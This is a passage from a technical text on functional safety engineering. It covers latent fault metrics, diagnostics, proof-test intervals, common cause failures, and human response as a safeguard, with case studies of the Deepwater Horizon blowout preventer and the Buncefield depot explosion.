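For the motor driver and the relay alone, the total rate is 28 + 25 = 53 FIT, or 50.2 FIT after subtracting the residual faults. The 25.2 FIT covered by the check are not latent, because the check detects them and the person driving feels the loss of assistance. With the start-up test, 2.5 FIT of relay faults stay latent and the latent fault metric is 95%, enough for ASIL D. Without the test, all 25 FIT are latent and the metric falls to 50%, too low even for ASIL B. The test changes the overall failure rate by about 0.2% and the latent fault metric by 45 percentage points.

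The latent fault metric is also an average over a whole design, so it has the same weakness as the single-point metric. In a chip-design example from *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues analysed a memory buffer with an error-correcting code, which stores a few extra check bits with each word so that a decoder can repair a wrong bit. They then enlarged the buffer from 16 entries to 1,024 and kept the same decoder.

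The larger buffer scores better than the smaller one on both the latent fault metric (87.5%, up from 76.6%) and the single-point metric (97.2%, up from 90.6%). But its unprotected control logic has 26 times as many possible faults (17,466, up from 658). If every listed fault is given equal weight, the latent fault metric rises less, from about 84% to 90%. The PMHF would show the increase in unprotected faults, because it adds up failure rates instead of dividing them.

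### Masking and detection

A latent fault doesn't have to be in a separate safety mechanism. In the three-copy circuit with a voter, the failure of one copy is a latent fault if nothing reports it. It counts against the latent fault metric but not the single-point fault metric.

Reporting the first failure can greatly reduce the chance that two copies are broken at once. Suppose each copy fails at 100 FIT and the circuit runs for 9,500 hours. If nobody learns of the first failure, that chance is about 2.7 in a million. If the circuit reports the first failure and a mechanic replaces the copy within 24 hours, the chance falls to about 1.4 in 100 million, which is about 200 times lower. The voter is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from the report and the repair.

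Tagliabò, Ciappa and colleagues (2016), in *Innovative approaches to optimize the functional safety analysis*, propose that, when calculating the metric, engineers separate safety mechanisms that detect and control a fault from those that only control its effects. They argue that this distinction should determine whether the covered share of a fault counts as latent. Under this approach, an engineer can't claim credit against latent faults simply because the output stayed correct.

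Error-correcting memory shows the same effect. If one bit in a word is permanently stuck, the decoder can correct it at every read, and the program never receives wrong data. But the usual codes can correct only one wrong bit per word, so they can't correct a second one in that word. If the memory reports its corrections, engineers may be able to replace the chip or stop using the damaged area before a second error occurs.

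Grosse and colleagues measured how much such reports matter for faults in the decoder itself. They studied a decoder from a general-purpose microcontroller used in cars and other products. It corrects single-bit errors, detects double-bit errors, and has a separate output for reporting each. They compared two arrangements of the same circuit, both with correction switched on. In one, only the double-bit output served as a diagnostic, while in the other, the decoder also reported the single-bit errors it had corrected.

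| Part of the decoder | Latent fault coverage, double-bit errors reported | Latent fault coverage, corrected errors reported too |
|---|---|---|
| Logic that can corrupt the data (1,250 faults) | 15.7% | 47.7% |
| Logic that only produces reports (214 faults) | 40% | 89.5% |

A broken decoder probably often "corrects" data that was already right, and a stream of reported corrections reveals the fault. The extra output also raised coverage of residual faults in the data logic from 32.4% to 42.2%. The better arrangement still leaves more than half of the data logic's multiple-point faults uncovered.

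### Diagnostics of diagnostics

Each new test or report can also fail. The start-up test checks the relay, but nothing in the steering example checks the start-up test. If its software always reported a pass, a welded relay could go unnoticed for the life of the car.

ISO 26262 generally requires engineers to analyze combinations of no more than two faults. They may treat a combination of three or more independent faults as safe unless their safety concept shows that it matters. This is reasonable for random failures. If there were a one in a thousand chance that the start-up test had silently stopped working, that would add about five millionths of a FIT to the steering system's total, which is too little to justify testing the test itself.

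The argument fails if the fault comes from a design mistake. Suppose a programmer's error makes the start-up test pass every relay, including welded ones. The test then has zero coverage in every car, and the true latent fault metric for the driver and relay is 50%, although the engineers' documents still show 95%. The risk can't be calculated by multiplying small probabilities, because the fault in the test is certain to be present.

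IEC 61508's third edition adds clause 7.4.12, which sets requirements for diagnostic functions. IEC lists the clause, about a page long in the 2025 draft, among the significant technical changes to the hardware part of the standard. The list doesn't specify how many layers of checking are enough. As a practical rule based on the arithmetic above, engineers can stop adding layers when the faults another layer would catch account for a negligible share of the target failure rate, provided they have tested each existing layer by giving it a real fault to find.

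### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean operated for BP, and exploded. Eleven people died. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams built by Cameron, sat on the wellhead at the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drillpipe and seal the well.

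If an explosion cut the rig off from the seabed, an automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close that ram. It acted when the rig's power and communications had failed, the preventer's two control pods had lost contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig was lost. The blue and yellow pods each contained two computers, each with its own 9-volt battery, and a 27-volt battery to operate the pod's valves. Any one of the four computers should have been able to close the ram.

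According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), both pods had hidden faults:

- In the blue pod, some wires were missing or disconnected. One computer therefore received signals as if the rig's power and communications had failed. It began monitoring the hydraulic pressure with power from the 27-volt battery, and this drained the battery.
- In the yellow pod, the valve that closed the shear ram had two coils, either of which could open it alone. One coil had its wires reversed. When both computers switched on their coils, the two magnetic fields cancelled and the valve stayed shut.
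- Also in the yellow pod, the 9-volt battery of one computer was flat.

The flat battery probably allowed the valve to open, because with one computer dead, only one coil received a command. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that the yellow pod most likely closed the ram that night. But the drillpipe had buckled and lay off-centre between the blades, so the ram punctured it without sealing the well. On this account, the hidden faults were not the reason the well stayed open, but they had reduced a system with four computers to one that worked only because two faults happened to cancel.

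#### How long the faults could have been there

The blue pod's battery could have been flat for up to ten weeks. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a technical study for the investigation, estimates that the battery began to drain when the crew deployed the preventer on 8 February. It ran down at an unknown time before 20 April, 71 days after the deployment.

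The wiring faults could be much older, but nobody knows their age. The laboratory that found the blue pod's faults did not examine how or when they arose. Internal emails suggest that Transocean staff rebuilt the yellow pod's valve on the rig, but the company found no documents to confirm it.

The batteries' age is also uncertain, because the rig had three pods for two positions and its records identified them sometimes by number, sometimes by colour and sometimes by position. Transocean's report implied that the blue pod's batteries were new in 2009. Engineering Services argues that the pod in the blue position was the spare, whose batteries dated from November 2007. Cameron recommended replacing the batteries after a year of operation. Engineering Services nevertheless blames the wiring for the dead battery, because the 9-volt batteries in the same pod still worked in later tests, although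 they should have had much more use than the dead one.

#### Why nobody found them

In 2003 the US offshore regulator commissioned a study of emergency systems on blowout preventers. The study found that deadman systems had almost no diagnostics. If the sensors, batteries or electronics failed, "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed". Before the accident, neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required deadman systems to be tested, and Engineering Services found no evidence that this one had been tested before deployment or on the seabed. The crew could not check the condition of the system's batteries from the rig.

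The crew regularly tested the blind shear ram by closing it. These tests could use a low-pressure hydraulic circuit with its own valves, but the deadman used a high-pressure circuit. The investigators found that the regular tests had not included the miswired high-pressure valve, so passing them showed only that the blades could move.

A full test of the deadman might not have helped much either. After the accident, the industry's standard began to call for cutting the power and hydraulic supply and watching whether the sequence runs. If the blue pod's battery had still been charged, redundancy could have hidden the faulty wiring in both pods during this test, as it had in use, because one working computer produces the same visible result as four. Engineering Services points out that a system could pass with up to three of its four computers dead, and that the design gave the crew no way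 to test the computers individually from the rig.

Cameron's factory test would have caught the blue pod's faults, because it runs each computer separately and cuts the supplies in both orders. The tester first removes power and communications, waits 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happens, and then removes hydraulic pressure, which should start the sequence within 15 seconds. When the tester reversed the order, the blue pod's wiring faults would have started the sequence before the tester removed power and communications, because the computer already had false signals that both had failed.

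Each coil in the yellow pod's valve opened the valve when switched on alone, so only a test of both together could reveal the reversed wires. Cameron's procedure and a 2002 Transocean bulletin both included that test, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had done it on this valve. Testing the whole system at once, however, could have missed the faults in both pods.

Another valve in the yellow pod had the same reversed wiring but was in ordinary use, adjusting the pressure on a seal that the crew operated during drilling. The rig's daily reports recorded no problem with it. Engineering Services tested a similar valve and found that pressing the button repeatedly, instead of holding it down, could possibly have made it work. After the accident, a Cameron technician noted that the original valve was "sluggish". If the crew did press repeatedly, they had noticed a symptom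 and worked around it without recognising the fault.

A test can also bypass the broken part. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, investigating the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, found that a high-level alarm had failed to sound as liquid overfilled the equipment. Technicians had tested the alarm by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This confirmed that a raised float would trigger the alarm, but not that liquid would raise the float, which turned out to be defective.

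Crew members knew about one weakness in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer and accepted it. The shear ram could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch drillpipe that the rig used at Macondo on every drilling day except the day of the accident. The crew had a manual workaround, but the deadman could not perform it. The weakness was dangerous for most of the drilling, but it was not latent in the sense of going unnoticed.

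#### What the investigators dispute

BP, Transocean, the regulator, the National Academy of Engineering and a presidential commission all considered whether the deadman worked on 20 April, and their published theories conflict with the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's conclusion. The main alternative is that the shear ram closed about 33 hours later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered another emergency function. Video shows that function operating, but the ram could already have closed by then. Transocean argued that the blue pod worked that night and its battery ran down afterwards, but the Board rejects this.

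They also disagree about why the pipe buckled. Earlier reports blamed forces pushing on the ends of the pipe or the flow of oil and gas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the most likely cause was the difference between the pressures inside and outside the pipe, but it can't rule out the weight of the pipe above. It asked BP and Cameron for data that would help settle the question, but neither company provided them.

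Some of the disagreement about the yellow pod came from a hidden fault in the investigation's own testing. In the first laboratory tests, technicians misread a switch on their test unit that selected whether one coil or both received power. Later work showed that its positions were the reverse of what they believed. Earlier reports had therefore stated that the miswired valve opened with both coils on, when in all but one case it had opened with only one on. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board repeated the experiment on a valve of the same type with the same wiring mistake. The valve stayed shut with both coils on and opened when one lost power.

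## Test intervals, reaction time and shared causes of failure

The blue pod's battery on the Deepwater Horizon could have been flat for up to ten weeks before anyone needed it. The protection a plant loses to hidden failures depends on how often they happen and how long each lasts. Diagnostics limit some of these failures to minutes or hours, and engineers rely on proof tests for the rest.

### Half a test interval

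If the tank's float sensor has no circuit to raise an alarm when its wire breaks, all of its dangerous failures are undetected. They occur at a rate of 1,000 FIT, or one per million hours. Technicians test the sensor once a year and repair it at once if it is broken.

Just after a test, the chance that the sensor is broken is zero. After t hours it is about λt, so it climbs in a nearly straight line until the next test brings it back to zero. The average over the interval is half the peak:

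PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures, and τ (tau) is the time between tests. With a yearly test, the result is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range. With a test every ten years, it is 0.044, in the SIL 1 range. The straight line slightly overstates the risk, but even after ten years the error is only about 3%.

The PFD is also the fraction of time that the sensor is broken without anyone knowing. With a yearly test, this is an average of 38 hours a year per sensor. In any one year, about 99.1% of such sensors don't fail at all, and the other 0.9% stay broken for half a year on average.

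Most tests therefore find no faults. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a component that fails twice as often as the float sensor and still passes its yearly test for about 56 years, on average, before its first failure. A site with 25 of these components would find a failure about every two years. A long run of passed tests could come from a good sensor or from a test that can't detect faults.

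Failures that the diagnostics do detect also cost some protection, because the repair takes time. In Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using Markov*, the fuller formula is:

PFD ≈ λDD × MTTR + λDU × (τ/2 + MRT)

MTTR is the mean time to restore the equipment after a detected failure, and MRT is the mean repair time after a test finds a hidden failure. The tank's whole trip has 3,100 FIT of dangerous failures, and its wiring alarm, now back in place, detects 400 FIT of these. If every repair takes eight hours, detected failures add 0.000003 to the PFD and undetected failures add 0.012, so the trip just misses SIL 2. To bring the PFD down to 0.005, technicians would have to test the trip about every five months.

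A detected failure leaves the tank unprotected for eight hours and an undetected one for about 4,400, so moving a FIT from undetected to detected cuts the unprotected time it causes by a factor of about 550. Most of this benefit depends on prompt repair. If a technician takes a month to respond to the alarm, the factor falls to six.

### Tests that miss something

The simple formula assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, this means that the test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones, and the repair leaves the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to reality.

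Proof test coverage is the share of the undetected dangerous failure rate that the test reveals. The failures it misses stay hidden until a real demand exposes them or until somebody overhauls or replaces the equipment. The formula therefore needs two parts, like the one for the steering relay's start-up test. If C is the coverage and T is the time to overhaul or replacement, it becomes:

PFD = C × λτ/2 + (1 − C) × λT/2

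Suppose the yearly test of the float sensor finds 80% of hidden failures, and the sensor stays in service for 20 years:

- 0.80 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0035, for the failures that the test finds.
- 0.20 × 10⁻⁶ × 175,200 / 2 = 0.0175, for the failures that it misses.

The total is 0.021, nearly five times the figure for a perfect test, and the sensor drops from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1. The fifth of failures that the test misses contributes five times as much to this total as the other four-fifths. The total is an average, and the sensor's PFD rises steadily from about 0.004 in its first year to about 0.038 in its twentieth.

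| Testing of a sensor with 1,000 FIT of hidden failures | Average PFD | SIL range |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, finds everything | 0.0044 | 2 |
| Every ten years, finds everything | 0.044 | 1 |
| Yearly, finds 80%, 20-year life | 0.021 | 1 |
| Twice a year, finds 80%, 20-year life | 0.019 | 1 |
| Yearly, finds 80%, full overhaul every five years | 0.0079 | 2 |
| Yearly, finds 95%, 20-year life | 0.0085 | 2 |

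As with the relay, testing the sensor more often barely helps, but a better test or a regular overhaul brings it back to SIL 2.

The calculation assumes that the missed 20% are particular kinds of failure that the test can never find. Rausand and Lundteigen mention that coverage can also mean the probability that the test catches a failure that is present, but they don't pursue the difference. If the test has an 80% chance of catching any failure, whatever its kind, then a failure missed one year will probably be found the next, and the PFD is only 0.0066. This puts the sensor in the SIL 2 range instead of the SIL 1 range that results from the first assumption.

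Shutdown valves are an example of why perfect tests are rare. Most stay open in normal operation, and it is almost impossible for diagnostics to find out whether an open valve would close. Closing one fully often means stopping the plant, which costs money, and stopping and restarting carries risks. Some plants therefore use a partial stroke test, moving the valve 10% or 20% of the way and back. This finds many stuck valves but can't show whether the valve would seal.

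Partial tests can make a valve safer or reduce how often it needs a full test. If a valve has 1,000 FIT of hidden failures, a partial test every two months that finds 80% of them, together with a perfect full test every year, gives a PFD of 0.0015, compared with 0.0044 with the full test alone. A plant that accepts a PFD of 0.0044 can instead save money by doing the full test only about once every four years.

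### How often shutdown valves fail their tests

The share of tests that find a failure is about λτ, which is twice the average PFD. Halving that share in field records therefore gives a rough average PFD without needing the failure rate or the test interval, provided that the tests find every failure.

Norway has an unusually long series of such records. Its offshore regulator, Havtil (2026), collects test results from every company that produces oil or gas on the Norwegian shelf, and the latest figures cover 2025. The most important item here is the riser emergency shutdown valve, which sits on the pipe that joins a platform to a seabed pipeline. If the valve doesn't close in a fire, the pipeline can keep feeding the flames.

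| Equipment | Facilities testing, 2025 | Failed tests, 2025 | Failed tests, long-term average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riser shutdown valves, all tests | 70 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, closing | 70 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, leakage | 68 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valves | 85 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Wing and master valves | 84 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2% |
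| Gas detectors | 73 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Fire detectors | 73 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |

The long-term averages start in 2005, or in 2007 for the riser, wing and master valves. In 2025, blowdown valves, which release pressure in an emergency, and deluge valves, which feed the sprinklers, were also slightly over their 1% norm.

A failure share of 1.6% implies a PFD of about 0.008 for a riser valve alone, which is close to the worst value SIL 2 allows. Riser valves fail their tests several times as often as the detectors. This fits the tank example, where the valve accounts for nearly two-thirds of the dangerous failures. The true PFD could be higher, because nobody counts the failures that the tests miss.

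The averages give every facility the same weight, regardless of how many tests it runs. A typical facility ran 19 tests on riser valves in 2025, so one failure gave it a 5% failure rate, and it could meet the 1% norm only by having no failures. Nine of the 70 facilities exceeded the norm that year, but 33 exceeded it on their long-term average, which is more informative.

The three-year average share of riser valves that failed to close fell until 2015, rose until 2021, reached its lowest level in 2024 and rose again in 2025. It was above the norm in every year that Havtil plots, from 2011 on. The regulator also found that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled in 2025. The safety-critical backlog shrank somewhat, but several facilities still missed their own schedules for that work. If such a delay turns a yearly test into one every 18 months, the probability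 of failure on demand (PFD) rises by half.

British data are more limited. *Investigations into the underlying causes of failures*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, began with a survey that found about 180 reported failures of riser shutdown valves, in tests and in real emergencies. A failure rate can't be calculated from that count without the number of tests.

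### Detection in time

A mechanism that detects a fault after the harm has happened provides no protection. ISO 26262 therefore defines a fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault in the car to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection and reaction together have to fit within this interval. IEC 61508 has a similar quantity, the process safety time, which runs from the failure to the moment by which the protective action must be complete.

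Suppose that an unwanted pull from the steering motor becomes dangerous after 50 milliseconds (the figures are illustrative). The software checks the motor current every 10 milliseconds. To avoid reacting to sensor noise, it commands the relay to open only after three implausible readings in a row, and the relay then takes 15 milliseconds to open. This takes at most 45 milliseconds, just within the limit.

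Then the engineers find that noise still cuts the steering assistance too often, and they raise the requirement to five readings. The sequence now takes up to 65 milliseconds. The check detects the same faults as before, but the engineers can no longer count on it to stop any of them in time, so its coverage for this hazard falls from 90% to zero. The motor driver's full 28 FIT now count against a limit of 10.

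For the tank, the process safety time depends on how fast the petrol flows in and how much room there is above the trip's sensor. If petrol flows in at 900 cubic metres an hour and the valve takes three minutes to close, another 45 cubic metres enter after the trip acts, so the sensor has to sit low enough to leave room for them. If a person has to close the valve, their response time must also fit within the process safety time.

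The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets out when engineers may take credit for diagnostics, and the rules depend on how often the protection has to act:

- For a function without a spare that acts frequently or continuously, the time between diagnostic checks plus the time to reach the safe state must be shorter than the process safety time. If the function acts on demand, it is also acceptable for the diagnostics to run at least 100 times as often as the demands.
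- For a function that acts no more than once a year, or one with a spare, the time between checks plus the repair time must be within the restoration time that the engineers assumed in their PFD calculation.

The factor of 100 makes it unlikely that a demand arrives before the diagnostics find a detectable failure. Such a failure goes unnoticed for half a diagnostic interval on average, so if checks are 100 times as frequent as demands, the chance that a demand arrives in that time is about 0.5%. For example, if workers open a machine's safety gate ten times a day, and each opening must stop the machine, the diagnostics have to run about every 86 seconds.

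The looser rule for rare demands is reasonable because a broken trip and a rising tank level are separate events, unlikely to coincide. An hourly check of the trip's wiring is fast enough if the repair follows within a shift. But the rule holds only while demands are rare, and designers usually have to guess how often the ordinary controls will fail.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose the plant fits a second float sensor, and either of the two can close the valve. If they fail independently and technicians test both on the same day, the chance that both are broken t hours later is (λt)². The average over the interval is:

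PFD = (λτ)²/3

Two sensors at 1,000 FIT with a yearly test have a combined PFD of 0.000026, about 170 times lower than that of one sensor. Squaring the PFD of a single sensor gives a figure a quarter too low, because both sensors are most likely to be broken at the same point in the year, just before the test.

The weak point is the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. Lundteigen's *Reliability Analysis* examines a pressure sensor that can read too low because of a calibration error, a leak of current to earth, or dirt in its connection to the vessel, none of which raises an alarm. A technician who follows a faulty calibration procedure will probably miscalibrate both sensors on the same day. If both share a connection to the vessel, dirt in it blocks both. Engineers call these common cause failures.

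The usual way to count them is the beta factor. Engineers assume that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable all the channels at once (a channel is one of the redundant copies). They then add the shared failures as if they belonged to one extra component without a spare:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β at 5%, the probability that both sensors fail is 0.000023 from independent faults and 0.00022 from a shared cause. Shared causes make up about 90% of the total of 0.00024 and move the pair from the SIL 4 range to SIL 3. Adding the second sensor reduces the probability of failure by a factor of 18, compared with 170 if all faults were independent.

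Adding a third sensor, with any one of the three being enough, would lower the total only to 0.00022. Using more identical sensors can't improve on a single one by more than a factor of about 1/β, which is 20 here. In Lundteigen and Rausand's slides, shared causes account for about 87% of the PFD when two of three sensors must agree and β is 10%.

Designers can lower β by separating the channels or using different kinds of sensor. Testing the two sensors six months apart also helps, because a shared failure then shows up at the next test of either one, after three months on average instead of six. That halves the shared part, provided that whoever finds one sensor broken also checks the other. It also makes it less likely that mistakes during a single test session disable both.

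Repairs can undo the gain from redundancy. Lundteigen and Rausand suppose that fixing a failed channel takes a month. If the plant disconnects both channels during the work and keeps running, the repairs add 0.0015 to the PFD, about 60 times the part due to hidden failures. If the healthy channel stays in service, their formula gives less than 0.00001. (The slides print 0.000037, but that leaves out the chance that a channel has failed in the first place.)

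The value of β is mostly a judgement. A checklist in the guidance part of IEC 61508 scores such things as physical separation, differences in design and staff training, and gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. The PFD of a redundant system is nearly proportional to β, so a pair of sensors with β at 10% has a PFD of about 0.00046, almost twice the figure for 5%. Operating records help where they exist. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), a collection of reliability data for safety equipment, used a wider set of these records to revise its β values.

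The 2010 edition requires engineers to include common cause failures in their calculations, but its method for β is only guidance. The third edition adds requirements on common cause failures to the hardware part of the standard, in Annex E. IEC's list of changes does not specify which method the annex prescribes or whether it sets a minimum β.

### Buncefield

On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. The vapour exploded, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday.

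The official account of the causes is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, by the two British agencies that jointly regulate major accident hazards (COMAH). They could publish it only after the criminal trials ended in 2010. Tank 912 had the same two kinds of protection as the tank in the examples above:

- A gauge sent the petrol level to a screen in the control room and set off three alarms at successive heights.
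- An independent high-level switch, set above all three alarms, was meant to close the pipeline valves and sound an alarm of its own.

Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50 on the Saturday. At 03:05 the gauge stuck at a reading below all three alarm levels, while the tank went on filling. The supervisors were used to relying on the alarms, and the tank's display was behind several other windows on the only screen. The switch did not work, and at 05:37 the petrol reached the top and began to spill from the roof vents. Just after 06:00 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped.

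#### The gauge

The three alarms all took their reading from one gauge, although they looked like three layers of protection. Their beta factor (β) was therefore 100% for any failure of that gauge.

The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance on 31 August, about once a week. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called in Motherwell Control Systems, its maintenance contractor. Nobody established why it stuck. The supervisors did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

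People soon noticed and cleared each failure, but they didn't treat it as a sign that the next was coming, and the failure rate went unnoticed. That rate also undermined the case for the switch. A gauge that sticks once a week sticks about 50 times a year. If one in twenty of those failures happened late in a delivery that nobody was watching, the switch would have to act two or three times a year, too often for the low-demand mode that suits an overfill trip.

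The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, and closing the valves would have taken minutes. Later versions of the gauge's software could raise an alarm when a tank was filling but its level reading wasn't changing. On this tank, that diagnostic would have turned the hidden failure into a detected one hours before the overflow.

#### The switch

The switch was nearly new. Workers had fitted it in July 2004, and technicians tested it periodically. Its lever had three positions. In normal use the lever was horizontal, and a rise in the tank's floating lid would trigger the switch. To test the switch, a technician raised the lever, which set off the alarm circuit just as the rising lid would.

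The lever's lowest position was for tanks where the same model of switch had to warn of a low level. On Tank 912 it only disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made its purpose clear, and Motherwell's staff seem to have thought it was there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without the padlock, so after each test the lever could stay in the lowest position or fall into it.

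The test found nothing wrong with the switch but could then leave it unable to work. This breaks one of the conditions for a perfect test, that testing causes no new failures. The formula λτ/2 is a poor estimate of the average PFD for a switch with this fault. If the lever drops as soon as the technician leaves, the PFD is 1 until somebody comes back, and more frequent tests don't lower it. The test could not reveal the fault because the technician began by lifting the lever out of the position that disabled the switch.

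People at the depot also tolerated failures they knew about. In the first week of April 2004, they knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, yet they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived on 1 July. Three months is a quarter of a year, so this failure alone contributed about 0.25 to the tank's PFD for 2004, which is worse than the SIL 1 range allows. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, ran without a working switch for at least nine months.

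#### The two together

The gauge and the switch were separate devices with separate sensors and failed for different reasons, so a beta factor for the hardware would have been small. But they shared the organisation around them. Motherwell supplied and installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site's fault log recorded neither problem reliably. The COMAH Competent Authority describes how the depot came to depend more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was frequently inoperable. Management never examined the two together, although one supervisor had seen the danger and asked for a back-up switch.

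The supervisors' screen also had a red emergency stop button meant to close the valves on all the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and some of the supervisors didn't know that. The only other ways to stop the flow in the pipeline filling Tank 912 were the high-level switch, a telephone call to another terminal and a manual call point on a neighbouring company's site. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors knowing, which cut the time to fill any remaining space by almost 40%.

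After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The first recommendation in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) was about systematically assessing the safety integrity levels (SILs) that such sites need. According to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*, a later group set new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown in 2009. A SIL assessment would have given the switch a target PFD and a test interval, but it would have revealed the problem with the lever only if somebody had also asked what state each test left the switch in.

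## When a person with a stop button counts as a safeguard

The emergency stop button at Buncefield was not connected. Even if it had been, a supervisor would have had to notice that Tank 912 was overfilling before pressing it, and nobody noticed for two and a half hours. Machine builders, chemical plants and car makers all use people as safeguards, and each industry has rules for how much protection an engineer may assume a person provides.

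### The emergency stop on a machine

The EU's machinery law, *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), requires manufacturers to take safety measures "in the order given". They must first design out the danger as far as possible, then add protective measures such as guards against the remaining risks, and finally tell users about any risks that are left. ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machine design, follows the same order and classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, used in addition to safe design and guards. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, classes it the same way. Bumpus and O'Donovan, consultants in machine safety, describe the stop under that standard as the last line of defence.

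The directive has the same rule, and so does *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), which replaces it on 20 January 2027. The regulation describes emergency stop devices as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

The button works only after someone has noticed the danger, and on many machines that is too late. Suppose the tool of a stamping press comes down in a third of a second. A person needs about a second to see that a hand is in the way and hit the button. A guard with an interlock stops the press as soon as somebody opens the guard, before the hand gets near the tool, and nobody has to notice the danger. The regulation also requires that the machine stop or not start if part of the interlock fails or is missing.

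A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if the button would not lessen the risk, for instance by shortening the stopping time. Where the law does require a button, it has to be easy to see, be quick to reach and work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. These rules make the button reliable once somebody presses it, like a better valve on the tank, but people nearby still have to do the sensor's job of detecting the danger.

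Engineers also have to choose what the button does. Bumpus and O'Donovan describe two kinds of stop. Category 0 immediately cuts power to the moving parts. Category 1 uses power to bring them to a halt and then cuts it, which suits a heavy arm that would otherwise coast. According to a European Commission document, the buttons on some mobile and construction machines are protected against accidental presses. This prevents needless stops but can also slow down someone who needs the button.

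The button is still worth having, because it covers dangers the designer did not foresee. A guard keeps hands away from a known hazard, but a colleague who sees a sleeve caught in a shaft can press the button without knowing how it got there.

The regulation adds rules for machines that learn or move by themselves. If a machine's behaviour evolves, it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If an autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless vehicle on a building site, has a remote supervisor, the machine must give that person a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and send an alert when a dangerous situation needs intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the link to the supervisor is inactive. Even when the link is working, the machine's own controls must perform the safety functions.

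The regulation covers machinery, and the EU's duty of human oversight for AI systems is in a separate law. The two rules still make a useful comparison, though the comparison is an inference and not part of the regulation. A developer who can retrain an AI system at any time has something like the power to correct a learning machine at all times. The rules for autonomous machines also require the alert and forbid operation without it.

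### Credit for answering an alarm

Process plants rely on people more than machine builders do, so their engineers have had to quantify how reliable a person's response is. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they estimate how often one accident scenario starts and multiply that frequency by the PFD of each protection that could still prevent the accident. A protection counts only if neither the event that started the scenario nor the failure of another protection can disable it.

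Suppose a tank's gauge sticks during a delivery once a year. A separate high-level sensor sounds an alarm, and the operator fails to respond one time in ten. An automatic trip with a PFD of 0.01 backs up the operator. The tank then overflows 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. If the alarm instead uses the stuck gauge's reading, as Buncefield's three alarms did, the operator doesn't count as a safeguard and the tank overflows once in 100 years.

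#### The conditions

An operator's response counts as a safeguard only under strict conditions. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, the alarm must announce itself, because a reading on a screen is not enough, and somebody must be at the alarm's location at all times. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, give an example from a site with 12 storage spheres, where operators switch from one sphere to the next when the level gets low. The sphere's own level reading and alarm earn no credit against a late switch, even though the site inspects them every year, because a wrong reading could itself cause the late switch. The paper allows credit for a second alarm, which uses the safety system's separate sensors and leaves more than an hour to act.

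The person must be independent too. Bridges and colleagues, who work for a process safety consultancy, give no credit to an operator for correcting their own mistake. The cause of the mistake, such as fatigue, illness, overload or a bad instruction, is probably still there when the alarm sounds. Purdue's slides also warn against taking credit for the operator more than once.

The operator needs enough time, too. Purdue's slides suggest about 20 minutes before the situation becomes hazardous. Bridges and colleagues want the maximum allowable response time to be no more than half the process safety time. They also want it to be more than ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or more than five if the whole response takes place in the control room. The response time includes noticing the alarm, working out what is wrong, acting, and waiting for the equipment to respond.

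A tank filling at 900 cubic metres an hour takes in 300 cubic metres in 20 minutes, so it needs that much room above the alarm. In a tank 25 metres across, that is 61 centimetres of height. The automatic trip, with a valve that closes in three minutes, needs only 9 centimetres. A plant that relies on its operators can therefore use less of the tank's capacity.

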